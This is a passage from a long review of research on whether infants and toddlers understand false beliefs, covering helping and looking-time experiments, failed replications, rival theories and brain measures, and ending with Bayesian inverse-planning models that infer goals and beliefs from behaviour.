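The boxes had pictures of building blocks on them. A woman and the child saw an assistant take a block out of each of three boxes, and the woman built a small tower. The assistant then opened the fourth box, which contained a spoon. The woman either saw this or had already left the room. She later came back with an empty bowl, so she could plausibly want either a spoon for the bowl or a block for the tower. She reached towards the fourth box and said she needed "it". The assistant then uncovered another spoon and another block and told the child to get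 it for her.

In one group of 18 infants, the woman had seen the spoon, and 12 infants gave her a spoon. In the other group of 18, she had not seen it, and 12 infants gave her a block, although they knew that the box she was reaching for held a spoon. The difference between the groups was only just significant (p = 0.046), and neither group was reliably above chance by itself. The difference became weaker (p = 0.092) when the researchers included 11 infants who had taken an object for themselves or given it to a parent.

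Nobody played a trick in this experiment, so secrecy can't explain the result. Buttelmann and colleagues argue that an infant relying on rules would need two new ones: people expect a box to contain what is pictured on it, and they expect to find what they have already seen inside. A simpler possible explanation is that infants gave each woman the kind of object she had last dealt with. The woman who hadn't seen the spoon had shown interest only in blocks, while the other had just discovered a spoon with the child.

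### Repeating the helping task

Other laboratories have had mixed results with the caterpillar task. Crivello and Poulin-Dubois (2018) tested 18-month-olds at a table and found that only 37% of 41 infants chose the box with the toy in the false-belief condition. In a larger second experiment with the boxes slightly further away, 58% did, which was still not reliably above chance.

Baillargeon and colleagues objected that infants may have grabbed a box on impulse because they sat so close. Poulin-Dubois and colleagues replied that few infants touched both boxes at once, which would be a clear sign of impulsive grabbing. They had used a table because the original procedure, which required infants to walk to the boxes, lost so many participants. The distance may still have mattered, since infants succeeded more often when the boxes were further away, but the two experiments give little support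 to the original result.

Priewasser and colleagues followed the original procedure more closely. David Buttelmann visited their laboratory, and they sent him videos of their procedure for comment. They analyzed 28 children between 20 and 32 months old. When the adult had missed the move, 11 of 14 children went first to the box with the toy. Another two opened the empty box first, but only to show the adult that it was empty, and then opened the other. Counting these two as successes gives 13 of 14. When the adult had seen the move, 8 of 14 still went to the box with the toy. The difference between the conditions was not significant by a two-tailed test (p = 0.077, or 0.42 if those two are not counted as successes).

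Priewasser and colleagues report that most children in the true-belief condition seemed not to know what the adult wanted. A child who is unsure how to help may just fetch the toy, and in the false-belief condition that choice looks like an understanding of belief. Powell and colleagues' result with the tiger is hard to interpret because their study had no true-belief condition to check for this.

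According to Poulin-Dubois and colleagues, two other studies also found that children responded differently in the two conditions but did not perform above chance in each. *Actions do not speak louder than words* (2020) similarly concludes that the original results are at least partly replicable but may depend on children's understanding of goals rather than beliefs.

In another helping task, from 2010, Southgate, Chevallier and Csibra had an adult ask for a toy in one of two boxes after someone had secretly swapped the boxes' contents. Poulin-Dubois and colleagues consider this a better test than the caterpillar task because its two conditions differ in little besides the adult's belief. But it has replicated less well, as attempts to repeat it found no effect.

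By contrast, Powell and colleagues fully replicated a 2012 task by Knudsen and Liszkowski in which two-year-olds can warn an adult who is about to make a mistake. The researchers interpret the result as evidence that children notice when someone is ignorant.

### A box that never held the toy

In the caterpillar task, as in the tiger version, a child who realizes only that the man doesn't know where his toy is could help in the same way.

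The two conditions also differ in ways unrelated to what the man knows. In the false-belief condition, the assistant moves the caterpillar secretly, which suggests that it belongs to the man and that he will want it back. In the other condition, he watches her take it and doesn't object, so he may seem to have lost interest. *Calling for Careful Designs for the Evaluation of Interactive Behavioral Measures* (Buttelmann, 2017) discusses a similar objection by the psychologist Jedediah Allen, who argued that children were responding to the social situation and not to the adult's mental states. Secrecy may also make the task feel like hide-and-seek, and young children often "help" the seeker by giving away the hiding place.

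Priewasser and colleagues tested this by adding a third box, which stayed empty. The adult put the caterpillar in one box, and the assistant moved it to another, with or without the adult watching. The adult then tugged at the third box. Whether or not she had seen the move, she had no reason to think the toy was there. If children use her beliefs to interpret the tug, they should conclude that she wants something else and help her open that box. If they had already decided from her earlier behavior that she wanted her toy, they should fetch it anyway.

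| What the adult had seen | Went to the toy | Went to the box she tugged at | Went to the remaining box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not the move | 18 of 26 | 6 of 26 | 2 of 26 |
| The move | 8 of 27 | 12 of 27 | 7 of 27 |

Children still went to the toy more often when she had missed the move. They must therefore have used something other than her false belief about its location to work out that she wanted it, and they could have used the same thing in the original task.

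Baillargeon and colleagues replied that three boxes were harder to follow than two, that children favored the middle one, and that children might not have known what the adult believed about the third box. The first two points have some merit. Just over half of all the children's choices in the three-box experiment were for the middle box, and when the adult tugged at the toy's old box, as in the original task, the difference between the conditions was not reliable. But these problems should have made it harder to find a difference, and they don't explain why one appeared when the adult tugged at a box that had never held the toy.

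The philosopher Pierre Jacob objected that a child who attributes a false belief to the adult might be puzzled by her tug and decide that bringing her the toy is the best way to help. He may be right, but if children bring the toy even when her belief can't explain what she is doing, bringing it is poor evidence that they used her belief to work out her goal. Poulin-Dubois and colleagues accept that the children may still have responded to her ignorance, because somebody who doesn't know where her toy is needs help finding it.

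### A rabbit that tried to help

Other experiments have tested how toddlers judge a helper who makes a mistake. In *Toddlers' social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs*, Woo and Spelke adapted the puppet show in which two rabbits help a bear get a toy from one of two boxes. After the bear had grasped the same toy several times, a pair of hands swapped the toys while the rabbits were either watching or absent. Each rabbit then opened a different box for the bear.

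When the rabbits had seen the swap, 17 of 22 fifteen-month-olds reached for the rabbit that opened the box with the bear's toy. When the rabbits had missed the swap, 19 of 24 reached for the one that opened the toy's old box, which gave the bear the wrong toy. Toddlers seemed to prefer the rabbit that had meant to help, even when its help failed.

An infant who tracks only knowledge and ignorance should have no preference in the second case, because neither rabbit knew where the toy was. Hamlin's ten-month-olds had no preference when neither onlooker knew which toy a puppet liked. Woo and Spelke's result is therefore harder to explain by ignorance alone than the caterpillar task is.

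It would require a lot of a toddler, though. She has to work out that the bear wants a toy and not a box, and remember where the rabbits last saw it. Then she has to realize that each rabbit chose a box based on this outdated information, infer which one meant to help, and like that rabbit even though the other one gave the bear what it wanted. Children under four who hear stories like this from adults usually judge the characters by what happened, not by what the characters intended.

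The boxes in this first experiment were transparent when the rabbits saw the swap and opaque when they didn't. Toddlers who saw opaque boxes might have preferred the rabbit that opened the bear's usual box because they thought the bear wanted that box open. Woo and Spelke therefore used opaque boxes in both conditions of a second experiment, in which 48 toddlers watched over video calls. Because the toddlers couldn't reach for a puppet, the researchers measured how long they looked at each rabbit when a voice asked, "Who do you like?" Toddlers spent 58% of their looking time on the well-meaning rabbit when it had seen the swap, and 57% when it had not.

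Infants tend to like characters who copy others, so they may have preferred the mistaken rabbit because it opened the same box as the bear. To rule this out, Woo and Spelke ran a third experiment in which the hands swapped the toys twice. The rabbits saw the first swap but missed the second, which returned the toys to their original boxes. The well-meaning rabbit now opened the box that the bear had never used, and 24 toddlers spent 58% of their looking time on that rabbit.

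These controls rule out the most obvious alternatives, and Woo and Spelke preregistered all the experiments. The toddlers could still have relied on a rule that people expect things to be where they last saw them. The experiments come from one laboratory, and the preference in the video calls was small. The experiments also depend on infants preferring helpers, but the study in 37 laboratories did not find that preference in younger infants watching a climber on a hill.

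Woo and Spelke also showed the events to 55 children aged six and seven. Nearly all could say where the mistaken rabbits would look for the toy, so someone who understands beliefs can follow the events. Yet even these children favored the well-meaning but mistaken rabbit in only about 65% of their answers. Surprisingly, a larger share of fifteen-month-olds, 79%, reached for that rabbit, although the two measures aren't directly comparable.

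Woo and Spelke suggest that toddlers pay more attention to beliefs when the beliefs show whether someone would make a good social partner. This could explain why their results are more consistent than results from experiments in which a stranger looks for a toy, but they note that nobody has tested the idea directly with infants.

### A bystander's belief about a ball

Another person's view might also influence infants' own expectations about objects. Kovács, Téglás and Endress (2010) tested this in *The social sense* with films in which a ball rolled behind a screen while a cartoon character watched. The ball then stayed or left, and the character went away before or after its last move. This produced four conditions:

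| What happened | Viewer thinks the ball is behind the screen | Character thinks so |
|---|---|---|
| The ball stayed, and then the character left | Yes | Yes |
| The ball left, the character left, and the ball came back | Yes | No |
| The character left, and then the ball left | No | Yes |
| The ball left, and then the character left | No | No |

The character came back and the screen dropped, and in the infants' trials there was never a ball behind it. Seven-month-olds looked longer at the empty space when the character thought the ball was there than when neither the character nor the infants did. The infants had seen the ball leave in both cases, so they should not have expected to find it. Kovács and colleagues concluded that infants automatically register what others believe, even when nobody is about to act on the belief.

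Adults did a similar task in which they pressed a key as soon as they saw the ball. They were faster when the character expected the ball than when nobody did, as if the character's belief had prepared them too. But Phillips and colleagues (2015), in *A Second Look at Automatic Theory of Mind*, traced this effect to an attention check that required adults to press a key whenever the character left. The character had to leave before the ball's last move to have a false belief, but left after it when its belief was true. The check therefore came closer to the end of the film when nobody expected the ball, and people respond more slowly just after responding to something else. Phillips and colleagues reproduced the original response times, but the character's belief had no such effect once the check came at the same point in every film.

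Infants pressed no keys, so this criticism doesn't apply directly to them. But it removes the adult result as support for suggesting that the infants' looks were an early form of something adults also do. The infant result therefore needs support from other experiments with infants.

### Remembering what someone else saw

Victoria Southgate, who led the 2007 eye-tracking study, has proposed that young infants are altercentric, meaning that they give priority to what others see. They remember an event better if somebody else watched it with them than if they watched it alone. If an object moves while the other person is away, infants may not update their memory and may still think it is where that person last saw it. This would explain why seven-month-olds seemed to expect a ball to still be there after they had watched it leave.

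Such a bias would cause mistakes, but it could still be useful. Young infants can do little with objects on their own and learn much of what they know from other people, so they benefit from remembering what others attend to and talk about. Southgate expects the bias to fade in the second year, as children begin to act on the world and develop a sense of themselves.

Manea and colleagues (2023) found the first signs of such an error. In their study, as described in *Altercentric Memory Error at 9 Months But Correct Object Memory* (Tebbe, Rothmaler and colleagues, 2025), eight-month-olds saw an object move from one hiding place to another while an agent wasn't watching. They looked longer when the first place turned out to be empty than when the second did, as though they had expected the object in the first. Twelve-month-olds looked equally long at both. But when the agent had seen the move,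 the eight-month-olds showed no memory of where the object was, so it was unclear how well they had followed the events.

Tebbe and colleagues used a different measure, the size of infants' pupils, which widen with surprise and mental effort. They tested 97 infants of about nine months and 79 of about 18 months. The infants saw an animated woman watch an object roll into one of two hiding places. The object rolled into the other place, either in front of her or while a curtain blocked her view. It then reappeared either from where it really was or, impossibly, from the first place.

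When the woman had missed the move, the nine-month-olds' pupils widened by about 1.5% on average if the object came out of its real hiding place, but by only 0.1% if it came out of the wrong one (a Bayes factor of 15.7). They seemed surprised to see the object appear where they should have expected it. This effect did not occur when she had seen the move.

The 18-month-olds showed the opposite pattern when the woman had missed the move. Their pupils widened more when the object came out of the wrong place, although this difference lasted less than a second and did not show up in the average over all five seconds. Their gaze just before the object reappeared was clearer evidence. They looked more towards its real location, whether or not the woman knew it was there.

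The evidence for a memory error at nine months is promising but not yet secure. In the true-belief condition, these infants should have been surprised when the object came out of the wrong place, but their pupils showed surprise for less than a tenth of a second. Tebbe and colleagues suggest that infants pay less attention to an object's place when someone else is watching it and nobody is about to act on it. The curtain may also have contributed to the error. It was down while the object moved in the false-belief condition, but came down only after the move in the true-belief condition. If the curtain distracted infants from the move, they would remember the first place for a reason unrelated to what the woman saw. Researchers could test this by lowering a curtain at the same moment as in the false-belief condition, but without blocking her view.

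### Passing a belief test by mistake

An altercentric infant could pass a false-belief test without any concept of belief. Suppose a woman puts a toy in a green box, and someone moves it to a yellow one while she is away. If the infant remembers the toy as still being in the green box, and knows that the woman wants it, the infant will expect her to reach into the green box. This prediction is correct because the infant's memory contains the same error as the woman's belief, so the infant needs to attribute only a goal to the woman.

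If infants always remembered the toy as being where the woman last saw it, that would explain all four conditions of Onishi and Baillargeon's experiment. It would also explain why older children could do worse than infants. Once children remember the toy's real location, they have to keep it separate from where the woman thinks the toy is.

Tebbe and colleagues tested this part of the proposal with other films that ended with the woman reaching for the object. If nine-month-olds remembered the object in the wrong place, they should have been surprised when the woman, despite her false belief, reached to its real location. Their pupils showed no sign of this surprise, and infants who made the memory error were no more likely to expect her to act on her false belief. The 18-month-olds looked ahead to the object's real location regardless of what she knew. Tebbe and colleagues therefore suggest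 that the bias may help infants learn from others without helping them predict what others will do.

The bias also seems to fade too early to explain many of the positive results, which mostly come from children of 15 months or older. It can't explain the helping tasks at any age, because a child has to remember which box the caterpillar is really in to bring it to the man. A child who misremembered it as being where the man thinks it is would go to the box he was already tugging at.

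## Rival explanations of the false-belief results

Each positive experiment on false belief also has a simpler explanation, so researchers who argue that infants understand false beliefs appeal to the experiments as a set. Baillargeon and colleagues cite positive results from 11 different methods as convergent evidence.

Poulin-Dubois and colleagues replied that "convergent evidence" has a weak and a strong meaning. In the weak sense, studies with different methods report similar findings. In the strong sense, children who do well on one test also do well on the others. Verbal false-belief tasks meet the stronger standard, because preschoolers who pass one tend to pass others that look quite different. If infants' looking and helping both depend on an understanding of belief, infants who do well on looking tasks should also tend to do well on helping tasks.

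### Whether the same children pass different tests

Dörrenberg, Rakoczy and Liszkowski, in *How (not) to measure infant Theory of Mind*, tested 66 two-year-olds in Hamburg. The children first watched the original films of the woman behind two windows. Then they played a game in which someone swapped the toys in two boxes, and a man pointed to one box and asked for the "sefo" inside. If he had missed the swap, the toy he wanted was in the other box. Finally, the children watched new films in which a man reached for a ball either in the box where he thought it was or in the other one. An eye-tracker recorded how long they looked and how much their pupils widened.

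The earlier findings mostly failed to replicate. When the woman in the original films missed the ball changing boxes, only 2 of 16 children looked first to the correct window, fewer than expected by chance. In the game, 12 of 32 children chose the correct box when the man had missed the swap. The new films gave more encouraging results. When the man was mistaken, the children's pupils widened by 11.2% on average if the first reach they saw went against his belief, and by 4.3% if it fit. Looking times on the first reach showed no such difference. Over both reaches, children looked longer at the one that went against his belief, but only if they had seen it first.

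The measures also showed little correlation with each other. Children whose pupils widened more at an unexpected reach did better in the game when the man knew about the swap (a correlation of 0.68), but not when he was mistaken (−0.04). Only looking time and pupil size were correlated for both true and false beliefs, and both were measured during the same films.

Two other studies had similar results. Powell and colleagues gave many of their infants both the helping task and the second looking-time task. Infants who had fetched the tiger looked at the two reaches for similar lengths of time (18.8 and 19.3 seconds), so they showed no more sign than the others of expecting the woman to act on her false belief. *Probing the depth of infants' theory of mind* compared pairs of tasks meant to measure the same concept in 18-month-olds and found no agreement either.

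However, results on different tasks can fail to correlate because each task measures a child poorly. In the Hamburg study, children who looked to the correct window in the first practice film were less likely to do so in the second (a correlation of −0.36). A measure this inconsistent can't be expected to correlate with others. The samples were also small, and with 24 children a correlation has to reach about 0.4 to be significant. Two-year-olds might therefore have a single understanding of belief that none of these tasks captures well, but then success on the tasks would also be poor evidence that they have it.

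### What the pooled studies show

A 2019 meta-analysis combined 56 false-belief conditions covering 1,469 infants under two. Correct responses were 1.76 times as likely as incorrect ones, or about 64% of all responses. The advantage was clear in violation-of-expectation tasks, but results varied widely between studies, and studies with small effects seemed to be missing from the literature.

The odds of a correct response also fell by about 10% with each later year of publication, which would amount to a drop of about two thirds over ten years. Effects often shrink this way when the first reports of a finding overestimate it by chance, but the decline could also have come from later researchers using stricter or harder tests. The 64% figure doesn't show which theory is right, because infants count as successes whether they understand belief or follow a rule about where people search.

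Baillargeon and her co-authors blamed some of the failed replications on children's lack of attention and motivation, as well as on changes in procedure. Poulin-Dubois and her co-authors observed that some replications found part of the original effect, some found nothing, and some found the reverse. They argued that one would expect such mixed results if the original findings were due to chance, though they did not claim that this had happened.

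The two sides also disagree about what counts as a replication. In a 2022 paper, the philosopher Jane Suilin Lavelle attributes this disagreement to the lack of an agreed theory of what belief is and how to detect it. FORRT's atlas lists this philosophy paper as the only replication of Onishi and Baillargeon's experiment, with a "mixed" outcome. The toy-crane study illustrates Lavelle's point because it could count either as a successful replication or as evidence against the original interpretation. Her argument is weaker for the two-window experiment, which other researchers repeated with the original films.

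### An early understanding that verbal tests hide

Renée Baillargeon, Alan Leslie and the philosopher Peter Carruthers hold that infants can attribute beliefs long before they pass the verbal test, and may be born with this capacity. On this view, three-year-olds fail the verbal test because answering a question also requires them to choose between possible answers and hold back what they know. If this is right, infants should pass any false-belief test they can follow, as long as nobody asks them a question.

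The variety of the positive results fits this theory best. For example, *Fourteen- to Eighteen-Month-Old Infants Use Explicit Linguistic Information* reports that infants revise the belief they attribute to someone when another person tells that individual where an object is. The finding that fits worst is that the 52-month-olds did better on verbal questions than in the mouse cartoons. If questions hide an understanding that looking reveals, these children should have done better in the cartoons.

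Wang and Leslie explain the difficulty differently in *Is Implicit Theory of Mind the 'Real Deal'?*. They argue that people start by assuming that others share their beliefs. This is usually a good guess, because most everyday beliefs are true, but people have to override it to attribute a false belief. On this account, the difficulty is part of reasoning about minds and should appear even when nobody asks a question. This would explain why neither preschoolers nor adults looked reliably to the correct side when the object stayed in the other box. But the toy also stayed in the other box in the watermelon experiment, where 15-month-olds succeeded. Perhaps judging a finished reach is easier than predicting one.

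### Two systems for tracking beliefs

In 2009, Ian Apperly and Stephen Butterfill proposed that people have two systems for tracking beliefs. They argue that reasoning about beliefs is demanding even for adults, because what someone does depends on how her beliefs combine with each other and with her desires. Infants don't have the memory or self-control for this, yet some experiments suggest that they can track beliefs. Apperly and Butterfill compare the two systems to those for number, where infants can keep track of three or four objects without counting, and adults retain this ability after they learn to count.

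On this theory, infants track something simpler than beliefs, called registrations. A person registers an object at the place where she last encountered it. If someone moves the object while she is away, she still registers it at the old place and will look for it there. An infant who tracks registrations can therefore predict where a mistaken person will look, even without a concept of belief.

But a registration, unlike a belief, relates a person to an object regardless of how she thinks of it. Low, Apperly and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive Architecture of Belief Reasoning in Children and Adults*, illustrate the difference with the morning star and the evening star, which are both Venus. Lucy can believe that the morning star is above the horizon without believing that the evening star is. But if she registers one there, she also registers the other, because they are the same object.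 The theory therefore predicts that infants can track where someone thinks an object is, but not what she thinks it is. Adults should have the same limit when they respond automatically.

This prediction makes the theory easier to test than most of its rivals. The theory's best support comes from experiments on how things appear to others. The repeated failure of tests about location fits the theory worst, because the early system should handle those tests well. Dörrenberg and colleagues add that the lack of agreement between nonverbal tasks is a problem for both this theory and the theory of an early concept of belief, since both expect the tasks to measure one basic ability.

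### Knowledge before belief

In *Knowledge before Belief*, Phillips, Buckwalter and colleagues argue that representing what others know is more basic than representing what they believe, and develops earlier. People can only know what is true. If the toy has moved to the yellow box, an infant with only a concept of knowledge can represent that the woman doesn't know where it is. But the infant can't represent her as thinking the toy is in the green box, because the infant takes that to be false. They think the capacity to represent knowledge evolved for learning from others, which would make people who know more than the infant more important than people who are mistaken.

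The theory predicts that infants will form expectations about a knowledgeable person but often none about a mistaken one. Powell and colleagues' looking times suggest this pattern, and their successful replication of the warning task is also consistent with the theory. In that replication, an adult came back for a toy, and 16 two-year-olds told him its location an average of 2.2 times per trial if he had missed it being moved and 1.0 times if he had watched.

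Woo and Spelke's finding that toddlers preferred one of two equally ignorant rabbits fits this explanation worst. The ManyBabies 2 result is also a problem, because the bear's ignorance affected toddlers' looks in the opposite way to what the researchers predicted. In *There's More to Consider than Knowledge and Belief*, Sobel (2021) accepts that the argument is coherent but points to many cases in which belief seems to develop before knowledge.

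### Explanations without attributed beliefs

The altercentric account attributes infants' success on false-belief tests to an error in their own memory. Its best support is a sign of such an error in nine-month-olds' pupil responses. The result it explains least well is that infants of the same age showed no surprise when a woman who was mistaken about an object's location reached for its real location.

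Other psychologists doubt that children attribute beliefs before about age four. Perner and Ruffman explain the infant results by associations and rules about behavior, and Heyes, in *False belief in infancy*, applies her novelty account to more than 20 experiments. These accounts fit well with children's sudden and consistent improvement on verbal tasks at about four, and they also fit the toy-crane result.

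The blindfold experiment is the hardest for Heyes to explain. Perner and Ruffman can explain it more easily, because infants could work out whether someone could see and then apply a rule about where people search.

### Whether infants understand how things appear to others

Tests about identity can separate these theories better than tests about location. In a 2013 experiment by Jason Low and Joseph Watts, an agent who liked blue things watched a robot go from one box to another with its blue side facing the agent. Inside the second box, the robot turned around, and only the viewers could see that it was blue on one side and red on the other. It then went back to the first box with its red side facing the agent. The agent should think there are two robots and look for the blue one in the second box.

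Three-year-olds, four-year-olds and adults all looked to the first box, where the robot really was, although four-year-olds and most adults gave the correct answer when asked. In a simpler test about an object's location, all three groups looked to the correct place. The two-systems theory predicts this pattern. However, Poulin-Dubois and colleagues report that adults' success in the location test replicated well in a larger study but disappeared once the researchers removed confounding differences between the conditions. The location test may therefore never have shown that people were tracking the agent's belief.

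Low and colleagues also describe a helping task in which an adult saw a toy rabbit go into a box. Someone then took it out, turned it into a carrot and put it back, either in front of the adult or while she was away. The adult watched the carrot move to a second box and then tugged at the first. If she had missed the change, she should think the rabbit was still in the first box. Yet most toddlers opened that box for her whether or not she had seen the change. In a version about location, they did respond to what an adult had seen.

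Supporters of early belief concepts cite the penguin experiment and another in which 17-month-olds watched a thief replace a rattling toy with a silent one. The infants looked longer when the silent toy didn't match the original, as though they expected the thief to want to fool the owner. Low and colleagues reply that a thief who wanted a rattling toy could have taken one from a closed box nearby, and that the owner would discover the trick as soon as she shook the toy. In their view, infants in the penguin experiment may have tracked which types of object the woman thought were present, rather than the identity of each object.

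Woo, Chisholm and Spelke (2024), in *Do toddlers reason about other people's experiences of objects?*, removed the need to follow a transformation. Toddlers aged 14 and 15 months watched a man opposite them reach for one of two pictures of faces, for example the one that looked upright to him and upside down to them. He then moved to the toddler's side, so they both saw the pictures the same way up. If the toddlers understood how the faces had looked to him, they should have expected him to choose an upright face again.

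Instead, they looked longer when he chose a picture that looked the same to him as before (18.8 seconds) than when he chose the other (16.1 seconds). They seemed to interpret his goal according to how the pictures looked from their own side. Another 32 toddlers watched the man choose pictures based on whether he could see them or a barrier blocked his view. These toddlers looked longer when he broke his pattern (21.2 versus 16.9 seconds), so they did take his view into account. The man moved in much the same way in both experiments, so confusion about his movements probably doesn't explain the toddlers' failure with the upside-down faces.

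The failure recurred in other versions, including one with a live actor and another in which the man turned the pictures over so that they were upright for him. Children of four and five who watched similar films correctly predicted the man's choice of face two thirds of the time. The man never interacted with anyone, so toddlers might do better in a more social situation. Toddlers may also assume that other people see things the same way they do unless someone tells them otherwise.

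*Seeing the World From Others' Perspective*, however, reports that how long 14-month-olds searched a box for an object depended on what another person believed the object was, but only in infants who could themselves understand that one object had two identities. This suggests that some failures in identity tasks come from trouble understanding the object, not from a limit on understanding minds.

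The table shows how the theories fare. "Yes" means that a theory predicts the finding, and "No" that it predicts something else:

| Finding | Early belief concepts | Two systems | Knowledge first | Altercentric bias | No mental-state concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infants expect a mistaken person to search in the wrong place | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | With a rule |
| Infants expect a mistaken person to search in neither place | No | No | Yes | Unclear | Without a rule |
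| Success on one belief task does not predict success on another | No | No | Unclear | Unclear | Yes |
| Toddlers consider what an actor can see | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | With a rule |
| Toddlers ignore how a picture looks to an actor | No | Yes | Unclear | No | Yes |
| Another person's belief about what an object is affects infants' search | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |

The pictures of faces are a particular problem for the altercentric account, because toddlers favored their own view of them at about the age when infants passed the watermelon test. The first row has the most published studies and the most failed replications, while the last row is based on a single study. If one gives these two rows less weight, the knowledge-first theory does best, partly because it attributes less to infants.

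### Signs of belief tracking in the infant brain

Brain measures avoid some of the problems with looking and helping measures, because infants don't have to choose where to look or what to do. In 2014, Victoria Southgate and Angelina Vernetti used scalp electrodes to record a brain rhythm that weakens when infants move or expect someone else to move. They found that infants expected an agent to reach into an empty box if she wrongly thought it held an object, but not into a full box if she wrongly thought it was empty.

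In 2018, Daniel Hyde and colleagues used light sensors on the head to measure changes in blood oxygen in the brains of seven-month-olds. The temporoparietal junction, which is active when adults think about beliefs, responded more when a person had a false belief about an object's location than when her belief was true. In *What does the infant brain tell us about human Theory of Mind?*, an essay for the website Cognition and Culture, the philosopher Pierre Jacob argues that infants have a theory of mind long before they pass the verbal test. He notes that supporters of the two-systems account can instead attribute the infant evidence to a minimal theory of mind.

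The brain results are compatible with most of the theories. The electrode study suggests which action infants expected, but not why they expected it. They could have used a rule about where people search, tracked registrations or misremembered where the object was. In the other study, a person with a false belief is also ignorant of where the object is, so the infants' response could reflect her ignorance rather than her false belief. The region that responded is also active in adults when something unexpected draws their attention, so its activity doesn't show that infants and adults have the same concept. Independent laboratories need to replicate both findings as much as the looking-time results.

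### What a concept of belief requires

Researchers can usually devise a rule to match any result after the fact, so they need to specify what an infant with a concept of belief could do that an infant with only rules could not. Butterfill and Apperly (2013), in *How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind*, argue that someone could track beliefs, within limits, without representing them as beliefs.

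Understanding belief requires recognizing that a belief need not be a relation between a person and a particular object. For example, a person can believe that there is no red ball in the cupboard. It also requires understanding how beliefs arise and affect behavior. Suppose a cook puts salt in a pie because she thinks it is sugar. To understand her mistake, one has to combine what she saw, what she took it to be and what she wanted. Her belief could also have come from a label or a friend, and it would lead her to act differently if she were salting soup. An infant who knows only that people search where they last saw things could not understand any of this.

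Researchers can also test whether infants represent the content of another person's belief. An infant who only follows a rule linking what people see to where they search has no second version of events to interfere with her own. If someone else's belief changes how long an infant searches, or makes her misremember where an object is, this suggests that she represents more than behavior. But it doesn't show that she understands belief, since an altercentric infant could respond this way without knowing that anyone is mistaken.

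Setting the standard too high would exclude many older children. Low and colleagues cite evidence that at about four, when children start to pass standard verbal tests, they also begin to understand how one object can appear to be two. Woo and colleagues point out that even older children have trouble with objects such as an eraser that looks like a die. A child may therefore acquire the concept in stages, and understand that people can be wrong about where something is before understanding that people can be wrong about what it is.

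A better test would give the same toddlers several trials in each of several situations, in which a person forms a false belief from what they see, are told or infer. Success in one situation should predict success in the others if toddlers use one concept of belief, but need not if they use a separate rule for each situation. The test would need enough trials in each situation to measure each child reliably, and none of the studies that compared tasks has had enough.

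## Inferring goals and beliefs from behaviour by computation

Psychologists can report that infants expect an agent to take a sensible path without specifying how sensible, or how confident the infants are. Anyone who wants a machine to work out people's goals has to quantify both. The usual method is inverse planning. A programmer writes a model of how an agent with a given goal would choose its actions, and the machine uses the model to work backwards from observed actions to the goal.

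### From a path to a goal

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, wrote this as a form of Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

The last term is the prior, the probability of the goal before the agent moved. The term before it is the likelihood, which comes from a model of planning. In this model, each step carries a penalty until the agent reaches its goal, and the more an action adds to the total penalty of the best route, the less likely the agent is to take it.

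Suppose a man crosses a square by a path that wastes no steps if he is going to door A and four steps if he is going to door B. Let the likelihood of a path be proportional to exp(−0.5 × wasted steps), and let both doors be equally likely beforehand:

- Door A: exp(0) = 1
- Door B: exp(−2) = 0.135
- P(A) = 1 / (1 + 0.135) = 0.88

The 0.5, called β, reflects how closely people stick to the best route. If β were 2, the same path would make door A almost certain, and if it were 0.1, the probability would be only 0.60. The result also depends on the prior. If only one person in ten uses door A, the probability is 0.45 with β still at 0.5.

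Baker and colleagues based their model on the teleological stance, so it does not represent the agent's beliefs separately and assumes the agent knows where everything is. They tested it with 16 adults, who watched a dot move through a maze towards one of three lettered goals and judged partway which one it was heading for. In some mazes, a wall had a gap that a dot heading for goal B would have used. When the dot went around the wall instead, people rated goal A nearly twice as likely as goal B, although the dot's latest steps suited both equally.

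A model in which the dot occasionally changed its goal matched people's judgments closely (a correlation of 0.97), but so did a simple rule that the goal is whatever the dot has just moved towards (0.96). When people judged the dot's goal at earlier points on a path they had already seen to the end, the correlations were 0.95 for the model and 0.91 for the rule. Inverse planning is therefore not needed to explain people's judgments for most of these paths. The best evidence for it comes from a few cases like the gap, where people took into account a route that the dot could have taken but didn't.

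*Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) extended the method from agents trying to reach a place to agents trying to help or hinder another agent, as in the scene with the climber on the hill.

### Adding what the person believes

A model that doesn't represent people's beliefs infers the wrong goals when those people are mistaken. Suppose a woman sees a toy in the left box and a ball in the right one, and someone swaps them while she is away. She comes back and reaches into the left box, which now holds the ball. Suppose also that she was equally likely to want either object, and that 90% of the time people reach into the box where they think the object they want is.

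If the model assumes that she knows what is in the boxes, she would reach left with a probability of 0.10 if she wanted the toy and 0.90 if she wanted the ball:

P(wants toy) = 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90) = 0.10

Now suppose the model gives a probability of 0.95 to her still having her old belief, and 0.05 to her knowing about the swap:

- P(reaches left | wants toy) = 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86
- P(reaches left | wants ball) = 0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.14
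- P(wants toy) = 0.86 / (0.86 + 0.14) = 0.86

A household robot using the first model would hand her the ball, and one using the second would hand her the toy. A third robot might register only that she is ignorant and expect her to pick a box at random. Her reach would then give it no information about which object she wants, leaving the probability at 0.50. The two-year-olds in Hamburg faced nearly the same problem in the "sefo" game, and most of them chose the wrong box.

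An observer can also use the calculation to infer a belief from a known goal. If the observer is sure that the woman wants the toy, but thinks it equally likely that she does or doesn't know about the swap, her reach to the left raises the probability that she doesn't know from 0.50 to 0.90. False-belief experiments depend on this inference, and their early trials establish what the woman wants so that her last reach can be evidence of what she believes.

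*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) presents a model that infers goals and beliefs together. In one of the study's films, a student leaves his office and sees a Korean food truck. He walks past it and around a building, finds a Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. Adults concluded that he most wanted Mexican food and had expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building. The Mexican truck was not in the film, so a model that considers only visible goals could not reach this conclusion.

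The model calculates what the student can see from each position, how that should change his beliefs, and how likely his next step is given his beliefs and desires. The researchers compared it with simpler models on 73 such films, each rated by 16 adults. These are the correlations with people's judgments:

| Model | What he wants | What he believed |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| His beliefs are always true | 0.72 | −0.02 |
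| Walking costs him nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| A rule based on which way he moves | 0.62 | 0.77 |

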